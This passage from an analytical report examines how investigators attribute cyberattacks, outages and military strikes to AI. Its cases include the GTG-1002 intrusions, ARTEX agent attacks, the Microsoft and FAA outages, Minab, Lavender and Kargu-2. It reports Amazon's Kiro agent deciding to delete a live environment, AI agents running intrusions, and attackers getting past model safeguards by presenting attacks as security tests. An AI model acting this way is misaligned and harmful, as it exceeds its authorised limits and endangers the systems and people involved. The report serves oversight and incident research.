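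Investigators can also identify an attacker without learning that it used AI. If GTG-1002 had run a model on its own computers, a victim might still have recognized servers that Chinese state hackers had used before, and a government might have publicly blamed China. The accusation would not have required evidence of AI use, and the intrusion would have been recorded as ordinary espionage.

News coverage can confuse the question of whether an AI tool was used with the question of who used it. In November 2026 Amazon reported on attacks that used ARTEX, an AI hacking framework. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that Amazon was moderately confident that ARTEX was involved. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon was moderately confident that the attackers were groups linked to China.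 The second version is probably right, because Amazon's Moses stated the use of ARTEX as a fact when summarizing the findings.

### What a victim could have seen

GTG-1002's victims could have seen scans, logins with stolen passwords, database queries and, in at least one case, a new account the intruder had created to get back in later. Human security testers using the same tools leave the same traces. Claude ran on Anthropic's systems and sent its commands through the group's machines, so a victim's logs would not normally have contained a prompt or the name of a model.

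Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI agent. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker's takeover of an Amazon cloud environment. Eight minutes is very fast for someone exploring an unfamiliar system by hand, but less remarkable for someone with a prepared script.

Speed can be a misleading sign that an AI agent ran an intrusion. Suppose AI agents run one intrusion in ten, and 80% of those reach administrator access within ten minutes, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 100 intrusions, 8 would be fast and run by AI, and 18 would be fast and run by people with scripts. A victim who blamed an AI agent for every fast intrusion would be wrong in 18 of 26 cases, or more than two-thirds of the time.

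Speed is better evidence that an attacker is using a model when the attacker has to respond to something new. A simple script can try thousands of passwords, but it can't read an unfamiliar error message and write a fix for it. An intruder who repeatedly does that within seconds is probably using a model. The victim needs detailed logs to see this, though, and an attacker can hide it by adding pauses.

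Volume is even weaker evidence of AI use. The FortiGate campaign compromised 600 devices between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, and people have automated that kind of attack for decades.

Code can also show signs of AI. Amazon thought the FortiGate attacker's software was typical of AI-generated code that nobody had refined much, partly because it failed in unusual cases, but inexperienced programmers write code like that too. Even if a model did write a program, a person may have run it months later, so the code can show that AI helped prepare the attack but not who or what carried it out. The agents used by Trend Micro's two groups, by contrast, wrote new tools during the attack. This might reveal an AI agent, but it also makes the intrusion harder to detect, because security software that looks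 for known tools is less likely to catch new ones.

These marks are becoming less useful as AI spreads. Mengesha and colleagues, drawing on reports from Google's threat intelligence group, IBM and Verizon, describe malware made with help from generative AI as common by 2026. If most attackers get some of their code from a chatbot, an investigator who finds such code learns very little about how one attack differed from another.

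The best sign a victim can find that an attack used AI is malware that contacts a language model while it runs. Google's group saw the first examples in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Recorded Future (2026) lists one called LameHug, which used the open-weight model Qwen after getting into a system. It links LameHug to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. A request from an infected computer to a model provider is hard to explain unless the malware used AI. But attackers who query the model from their own server, as GTG-1002 did, leave no such request for the victim to find.

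### When no developer is watching

Nearly everything the public knows about AI involvement in the GTG-1002 case comes from Anthropic's records. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, those records would not have existed, and nobody could have noticed a suspicious pattern across accounts, banned the accounts or warned the targets. The attackers' computers might have held the same evidence, but investigators would have had to seize them or find them exposed online.

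The ARTEX case, which is somewhat similar, shows what investigators can still learn. ARTEX is open-source software that turns plain-language instructions into an attack run by several AI agents. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorized security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and others had been using it since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the alert covers attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

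ARTEX relies entirely on outside models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These were cheap and capable, and showed no visible safeguards when the attacker presented the job as a security test. Some attackers may therefore be sending their requests to a company that keeps logs. Those logs help a victim only if the company checks them and shares what it finds, and a victim in Seoul or Chicago may have no practical way to make a foreign provider do either.

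Investigators instead learned about ARTEX from the attackers' own systems and requests. The FBI's account of which models the attackers used comes from an analysis of ARTEX installations they controlled. Amazon runs decoy systems that imitate real targets, and between 3 October and 5 November ARTEX agents sent them requests that included the agents' working memory. This is excellent evidence that AI was involved but much weaker evidence of harm, because Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Such claims need checking, as Claude's invented passwords show.

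It also helped that many attackers used the same framework, because researchers who know how ARTEX behaves can look for it in other networks. Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms. GTG-1002 built its framework privately, so defenders had no earlier copy to study. ARTEX's developer took it offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

Press accounts of the alert agree on most of this, but they differ on what its largest number counts. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA reported that an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 other organizations' systems. IBTimes UK and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describe attempted sign-ins, and IBTimes UK adds that these were not confirmed breaches. The weaker claim is safer, and a database that accepted the stronger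 one could record 2,250 organizations as victims when intruders had only tried to sign in to their systems. The alert also counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, but that figure doesn't measure crimes either, since some of the panels may belong to legitimate testers.

The alert mostly left open who was responsible. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that the FBI named no government and gave no victim total. According to The Vanguard USA, the security company CrowdStrike had earlier attributed ARTEX attacks on about 140 targets in 11 days to a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. Anyone can download the framework, so finding it in a network does not show who used it there.

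The FBI asked victims to preserve their records. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) lists these records, and most are sign-in and audit logs from Microsoft's cloud services. The logs can show which accounts an intruder used and what the intruder did with them, but they are much less likely to show whether a model was choosing the next step.

### Counting AI-enabled breaches at financial firms

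Mengesha and colleagues examined whether AI-enabled breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees were becoming more common, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, while the OECD's monitor had three and then four. The researchers' procedure requires at least three matches in each period to report a trend, so the AI Incident Database had too few and the OECD's monitor had just enough.

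Verizon's records of confirmed breaches are much fuller, but they give conflicting answers:

| Breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 927 | 1,300 |
| Firms known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Breaches rose by about 40% across the sector but fell by more than half at firms known to be large. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organizations gave Verizon data. There are enough firms of unknown size to turn this fall into a rise. If the same share of them was large in both years, breaches at large firms rose if that share was above about 27%. The firms of known size don't establish whether it was, because large firms made up 42% of them in the first year and 12% in the second.

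No source sorts these breaches by AI involvement, so the researchers had to assume how common it was. They count a breach as AI-enabled if AI supported the attack in any way, and they think nearly every sophisticated attack on the sector now meets this standard. That may well be true, but it makes their count of AI-enabled breaches close to a count of all sophisticated breaches. Very few might count under a stricter test, such as requiring that the breach would not have happened without AI, and the public evidence is consistent with either result.

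Anthropic gave Verizon its own data on 793 users who had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user had sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. No published source matches these requests for help to the breaches Verizon counts, in which firms lost data. GTG-1002 falls within the second year, and its targets included financial institutions. Anthropic did not name the organizations that were breached, so outsiders cannot tell whether to add a bank to the count.

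The researchers also lacked the total number of attacks, including failed ones, because nobody publishes it. They could estimate only the number of possible targets, between 1,500 and 2,500 financial firms worldwide that are large enough to count. They think AI-enabled attacks probably increased, but they label the trend "unclassifiable" because they could measure neither the harm nor the number of attacks well enough.

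They suggest that government authorities might do better, since financial firms report breaches to them directly. Those reports could show how many large firms lost data, but would show AI's role only where a firm had identified it.

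## The November 2026 outages and the question of whether AI was to blame

On Thursday 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. The next afternoon, less than five hours after the service recovered, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped most takeoffs nationwide because radar and radio signals had become unreliable. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that social media users quickly blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI.

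The evidence published since the outages points to ordinary network failures in both cases. Suspecting AI was still reasonable. AI agents had broken into several organizations that year, and the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX on the same day as the ground stop. The FAA had just expanded SMART, an AI planning tool that gives air traffic controllers recommendations. Officials who denied that AI was involved were probably right, although they said so before they knew what had gone wrong.

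### How the two networks failed

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handled Exchange Online's network connections. A fix for an earlier problem had introduced the defect in July. Under heavy load, it made processes inside a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had run its load tests only on older, weaker hardware, where the defect was less likely to appear, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

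On 12 November several ordinary conditions coincided. At 01:07 UTC a routing problem pushed traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange Online used. About 15 hours later, with nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, North American demand reached its daily peak. Servers froze, and traffic-management software sent their connections to the remaining servers, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If demand stays constant, losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on each remaining one, and losing 80% multiplies it by five.

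The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's National Health Service, and cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the affected customers.

Starting at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, signals became unstable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that direct high-altitude aircraft (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The ground stop lasted from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air when it started, but they could still land because the FAA never completely lost radar or communications. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, affecting over 1.5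 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing a copper line with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports the account FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through. That flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network.

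A second router, installed weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, started sending out data at the same time, and Bedford's account doesn't fully explain why. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* says contractors had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without problems.

### Denials that came before the causes

Officials addressed the AI theory within about a day of each outage, while their explanations of the cause took much longer to settle.

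| Date | Statement about AI | What officials then said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| By about 13 November | Microsoft: the problem was "not related to cyber or AI" | An earlier network capacity upgrade, exposed by a recent network change |
| 13 November | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin: no evidence of AI-related interference. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy: SMART could not have affected events | Overloaded switches and routers, for an unknown reason |
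| 14 November | Bedford: "zero evidence of anything AI-related" | A bad installation, a bad configuration or a flawed router |
| 15 November | No new statement | Microsoft's preliminary report: the July defect. Duffy: still no root cause for the ground stop |
| 20 November | Microsoft's denial stands | Microsoft's final report: the July defect and the conditions that exposed it |
| 1 December | No new statement | Bedford: a bad installation, still a preliminary finding |

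Bedford made his "zero evidence" remark 17 days before he gave Congress even a preliminary cause. The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage* reports both the remark and his admission that the precise technical reason was still unknown. By then, the network had recovered after the FAA cut off the sites in Arkansas and Texas, which was fairly convincing evidence that the flood came from those sites. But it didn't show why the routers had misbehaved, or who or what had chosen their settings.

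Duffy's argument about SMART was more specific. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports his explanation that the tool has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the two main systems that controllers use to track aircraft. That argument would be strong if either system had been the source of the failure, but the flood was in the telecommunications network that carries data between sites. The relevant question was therefore whether SMART could send traffic over that network, which Duffy's reported answer left open. Later evidence from El Dorado traces the flood to a newly installed router, which makes SMART a very unlikely cause.

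Microsoft was also more certain about whether AI was involved than about what caused the outage. Its first public explanation mentioned a capacity upgrade, while its reports traced the outage to the July fix. The two accounts may partly overlap, because a Microsoft executive later said that newer servers with more processor cores had exposed the defect. Internal memos suggest that the response was confused. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, and that one executive complained that scattered diagnostic data made it hard to keep a shared record of hypotheses and decisions.

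A company can sometimes rule out one kind of AI involvement in a failure before it understands the cause. If no AI agent has permission to change a server, for instance, engineers know that an agent didn't make the change. But Microsoft and the FAA didn't publish such evidence with their first denials.

Both organizations also had reasons to want AI cleared of blame. Microsoft sells AI products, including Copilot, which the outage took down. The FAA had just given SMART a larger role. Duffy's department was already asking Congress for more money to replace old equipment, so a failure of old equipment suited him better than a failure of new software. After the ground stop, he nearly doubled his request, to about $50 billion. These interests are a good reason to ask for the records, though they don't show that the denials were false.

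### What it would take to rule AI out

"No evidence of AI" can mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had barely started. Suppose AI contributed to 100 out of every 1,000 large outages, and investigators doing a quick check on the first day find its role in 20 of those 100. Of the 980 outages in which they find nothing, 80 still involve AI, so finding nothing lowers the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 10% to about 8%.

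Now suppose a full investigation finds AI's role in 95 of the 100 cases. It leaves 905 outages with no evidence of AI, and only five of them involve it, or about 0.6%. An official could truthfully announce "zero evidence" after either search, but only the second gives much evidence that AI was absent. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that neither search blames AI by mistake.)

A full search would need at least these records:

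- Change records, which list what changed before the failure, when, and who approved it. Investigators must go back far enough. At Microsoft the important change was four months old.
- The authorship of code and configuration. A version history names the person who submitted a change, but that person may have copied it from a chatbot. Unless the company records its use of coding assistants, investigators have to ask.
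- Agent logs, which show which AI agents could alter the system and what they did before and during the failure.

For the Microsoft outage, the public has a detailed account of what changed but knows much less about who or what wrote the July fix. Press reports word the company's denial differently. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) says the outage was unrelated to "AI agents", the outlet's later article says "AI tooling" did not cause it, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools. If an engineer had written the July fix with a coding assistant, the "AI agents" statement would still be true, but El Cronista's version probably would not. Microsoft could settle this by describing how its staff wrote and reviewed the fix.

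Investigators may find it harder to rule out AI as a cause of the next outage. Microsoft plans to give its engineers AI agents that analyse data on the health of its systems. If those agents influence how staff respond to a failure, investigators will have to examine the agents' advice as well as any changes the agents made.

In the FAA investigation, the problem is that a contractor holds much of the evidence. On 2 December Duffy told senators that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs from the day of the ground stop. The company replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had started reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but not copy them. Bedford told reporters that the agency had been unable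 to interview the technician, who could explain what instructions and tools he had relied on. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it.

Those involved disagree about almost everything else. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Duffy says the router was sound but that L3Harris configured and placed it badly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the device, says it worked as configured and isn't technically a router (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*).

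This quarrel is some evidence against a role for SMART, because L3Harris would have had a strong reason to point to the FAA's own AI tool if its logs had shown SMART causing the flood. L3Harris would have had no such reason to mention any AI it used in its own work, but nothing public suggests that it used any. The known chain of events, from a damaged fibre line to a forced installation, also explains most of what happened without involving AI.

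*Entrepreneur*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, suggests a more indirect way AI may have contributed to that month's wave of outages. AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos find software flaws so quickly that companies are issuing far more patches, and any patch can break something. Microsoft reportedly fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. This could explain why outages might become more common in general, but it fits these two poorly. Microsoft's defect dates from July, before that update, and no public evidence shows that AI found the problem the faulty change was meant to fix. The ground stop followed a hardware installation.

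On present evidence, blaming AI for either outage would be a false attribution. This mistake could easily enter a database that relies on news coverage, because even articles that debunk the theory mention both AI and the outage. The outages were so large that one wrong entry could also change which field appears to have had the first AI disaster.

### Amazon's Kiro and the meaning of user error

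Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved in an earlier cloud outage but denied that AI was the cause. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

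Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also stressed that the interruption was small. The interruption affected the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's regions.

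The two descriptions are compatible. Someone had given Kiro too much access, which made the deletion possible, and Kiro then chose to delete the environment. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat would sensibly start with the permissions, since narrower ones would prevent such mistakes by both people and agents. Someone deciding how far to trust coding agents would care more about Kiro's choice.

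Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that a person could have caused the same interruption, but not that a person would have been as likely to. Suppose engineers with excessive permissions wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent does so once in 1,000. Handing the work to the agent then makes the accident ten times as likely, even though better access controls would have prevented it in both cases. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The reliability of that statement depends on how carefully Amazon compared the rates of mistakes with and without AI tools, and it has not published such a comparison.

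If the newspaper's account is right, the interruption was both an AI incident and an access-control failure. As with OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, the AI is still part of the chain of events even though a person also made a mistake. A database that allowed only one cause per incident would have to leave out one of the two, and a company that sells the agent would probably prefer to list only the access-control failure.

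Outsiders have little chance of settling the dispute. Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and ran the service that failed, so it holds the agent's logs, the permission settings and the change records. The public learned of the case about two months later, and only because people who knew about it told a journalist.

### Deciding what to do before anyone knows the cause

The FAA could act before it knew whether AI, a foreign government or a technician was responsible. Unreliable radar was reason enough to keep aircraft on the ground, and cutting off the two sites helped whatever the cause was. Officials still had to consider worse explanations. Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still hasn't rule out a cyberattack hit the FAA*, reports that intelligence and security agencies joined a call and looked for the chatter and digital "footprints" that usually accompany an attack. They found none.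 Two days after the ground stop, the FBI was helping to investigate, and Duffy still had not ruled out an attack.

If the agencies had found signs of an attack, some decisions would have depended on who was behind it. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organization, explored this problem in a crisis exercise about a "robot insurgency", in which uncertainty about the attacker shaped the participants' choices.

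A government that blames a rival state for an attack may want to threaten it or retaliate. But if the attacker is an AI system acting without anyone's orders, the rival may also be a victim, and its help may be needed to shut the system down. Retaliating against the wrong party could start a second crisis and make that help impossible to get. Waiting for certainty is also dangerous if the attack is spreading. The safest early steps make sense under either explanation, such as isolating damaged networks and preserving their logs.

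A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis, can show which options participants consider and what information they ask for. It can't show how likely such an attack is, because the organizers decide that it happens. It is also weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because participants don't risk losing a city or an election if they choose badly. Nor can it show how long a real investigation would take, because the organizers control when the evidence arrives. Nearly three weeks after the ground stop, the US government was still arguing with its contractor about access to the logs.

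## Air strikes planned with AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces were using AI to plan strikes in that campaign, and members of Congress soon asked whether AI had helped pick the school as a target. By mid-October the Pentagon had not answered.

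Several newsrooms have explained convincingly why the missile hit a school, but the public record doesn't establish what AI contributed. The newsrooms' accounts of its role are vague and partly conflict, and the records that could settle the question are classified.

### What happened at Minab

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the deaths. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys and girls in separate rooms, though many early reports called it a girls' school. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians in war, spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, while press reports cite Iranian state media for figures as high as 182.

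Outsiders worked out fairly quickly what had hit the school. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions, which ruled out a stray missile. A video that appeared the next day showed a missile hitting a building near the school. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that eight munitions experts said the missile looked like a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires and neither Iran nor Israel owns.

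The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016 and a play area outside the school by 2017.

Official US statements have been few and cautious. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign. On 19 May he said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026) records that by June the US had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not admitted harming civilians. Later that month President Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the US was responsible.

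Unnamed sources have said much more. On 11 March, 11 days after the strike, the New York Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible and pointed to outdated target data. A US official confirmed this to The Washington Post. An official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who develop targets never learned of it. In July, three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

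These accounts are consistent with each other, though the newsrooms may share some sources. A US missile very likely hit the school because the target data was years out of date.

### Whether AI helped choose the school

There is good evidence that AI helped plan the campaign as a whole. The main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described it publicly at a Palantir conference in March. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then works out which unit could best strike a target and with which weapon. Cooper confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decisions.

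Sources differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into the American version of Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. An unnamed source in The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* says it helps staff get through intelligence reports faster and that humans are responsible for choosing targets. Both could be true, since an officer can still choose targets from the top of a list that Claude has ranked.

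The evidence about the school itself is much weaker. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested and prioritized targets for the campaign and that the school was on a US target list, but it did not establish that Maven had put it there. A former senior defence official warned the paper against assuming that it had, because the US had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades and the official would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on one.

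In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed analysts for missing public information about the school and changes in satellite images. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But that shows only that a well-used AI system might have prevented the strike, and is little evidence of what the military's AI did. His account is also partly inference, because much of it rests on how the US normally picks targets. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the main problem was not the AI. His view is also partly inference, since he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

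Bloomberg later reported a different finding. According to its story *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which The Straits Times carried in October, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This is the best public evidence of AI involvement, but "over-reliance" could describe very different failures. Maven might have recommended the school based on an old database entry, staff might have wrongly assumed that the software had checked the site, or AI might have produced targets too quickly for anyone to check them properly. Only in the first case would it be fair to say that AI helped select the school.

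The military's response to the strike also hints that Maven may have contributed to the error. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a second-hand summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven that let it reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Maven probably did this badly or not at all before the strike. But the military might have made these changes even if Maven had played no part in the error.

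The school probably passed through Maven at some stage, because the campaign relied on it. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Maven or Claude made the strike more likely. Someone reviewing Minab for an incident database could reasonably have rejected it as a false attribution in March, after reading Albergotti's article, and accepted it in October, although the Pentagon had released no new evidence on AI in between.

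When Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March over a ban on its products, even its lawyers relied on media reports to show that the military had used its tools in Iran. They may have known more than they could say in public.

### From sensor data to a strike

Several stages of planning can involve AI, and each could leave a different record. The table combines press descriptions of the American process with the records that such systems could plausibly keep. The Pentagon has not disclosed which of these records it kept for Minab.

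| Step | Where AI can enter | Record it could leave | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors collect images and signals | Software picks out vehicles or buildings | Dated images, with the software's labels and confidence scores | Intelligence agencies; anyone can buy some commercial satellite images |
| Analysts file a site in a target database | Software extracts or compares information | Sources, edits and the date of the last review | The agency responsible for the entry, and Centcom |
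| Staff nominate and rank targets | Maven suggests targets; a language model summarizes reports | Prompts, answers, rankings and the data behind them | Cleared military staff, perhaps cleared contractors |
| Analysts and lawyers review the target | Software flags changes or drafts a legal argument | Warnings, who dismissed them, and how long the review took | Reviewers, commanders and investigators |
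| A commander approves the strike | Software proposes a unit and a weapon | The options shown and a named approval | The chain of command and investigators |
| The weapon hits, and staff assess the damage | Software compares images from before and after | Launch data, images and missile fragments | The military; anyone who can reach the site can examine fragments |

The second row matters most at Minab. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. If an entry wrongly lists a school as a naval building, an AI system that ranks targets can work as designed and still recommend the school. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure has little bearing on this error, because the building was where the database placed it but its use had changed.

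An investigator with all the records could probably work out what AI contributed. If the school's entry on the list predated Maven and no AI output mentioned it, the software had little to do with the choice. If Maven had moved the school up the list a week before the war, it would be hard to deny that the software played a part. Outsiders can get only some of the images and whatever is left at the site, and neither shows how the school got on the list.

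### How human approval changes the record

American officials say that a person approves every strike. But NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the military, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved and wasn't seeking that detail.

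If the officials are right, each strike has a named person who could have refused it, and investigators can attribute a mistake to that person's decision. If the mistake began with an old database entry, they can call it an intelligence failure instead. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a record that includes nothing else omits what the software suggested and how much it influenced the decision.

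Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Human reviewers catch 30 of the mistakes and approve the other 20. A record that lists only the final decision on each strike would show 20 human errors and no AI errors, even though the AI system proposed all 20 of those targets.

Questions from outside can follow the same pattern. In July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, sent the Pentagon seven questions about Minab. They covered how analysts report concerns, why the school stayed on the list and when the report would come out. None mentioned AI, and the Pentagon could have answered them all without revealing whether Maven had recommended the school. The questions made sense at the time, because the leaks up to then had mostly blamed analysts.

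There is good reason to keep the focus on people, because commanders have legal duties that software can't have, and an officer who could blame Maven might check its suggestions less carefully. But as with the Hugging Face intrusion, an inquiry can hold people responsible and still record what the software did.

The value of an approval depends on how much time and information the reviewer had. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Israeli intelligence officers had described something similar in Gaza two years earlier.

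### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. The system learned from data on known militants and searched for people with similar traits, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

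According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90% of the time. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed.

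The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later evidence makes that denial hard to accept in full. The Guardian found a video of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. He was talking about fighting in 2021 and said people made the decisions. In April 2025 the New York Times, relying on unnamed Israeli and American officials, reported that Israel had used Lavender to help choose targets early in the Gaza war. The Times had also reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

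There is good evidence that Lavender existed and helped find people to attack. The evidence for the 20-second reviews and the 90% accuracy is still mainly the officers' testimony. Outsiders can't link particular deaths to Lavender's scores, because the scores and approvals are in Israeli military files. The public learned about the system roughly six months into the war, but families in Gaza still can't find out whether it marked their houses.

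### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

In a case from Libya, it is unclear whether a human approved the attacks. In a 2021 report, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Security Council described fighting there in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive and crashes into its target. The panel also wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

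Some news outlets reported this as possibly the first time a drone had attacked people on its own, but the passage doesn't say that. It groups the Kargu-2 with ordinary drones and other munitions, without making clear which of them hit what. It describes what the weapon could do without a data link, but doesn't show that anyone used it that way. It also doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

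Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but the debris is much the same whether the drone picked its own target or a person steered it. Records from the drone or its control station might show which happened, if anyone kept them. An autonomous attack is possible, but the public evidence doesn't prove that one occurred.

### Reasons for secrecy

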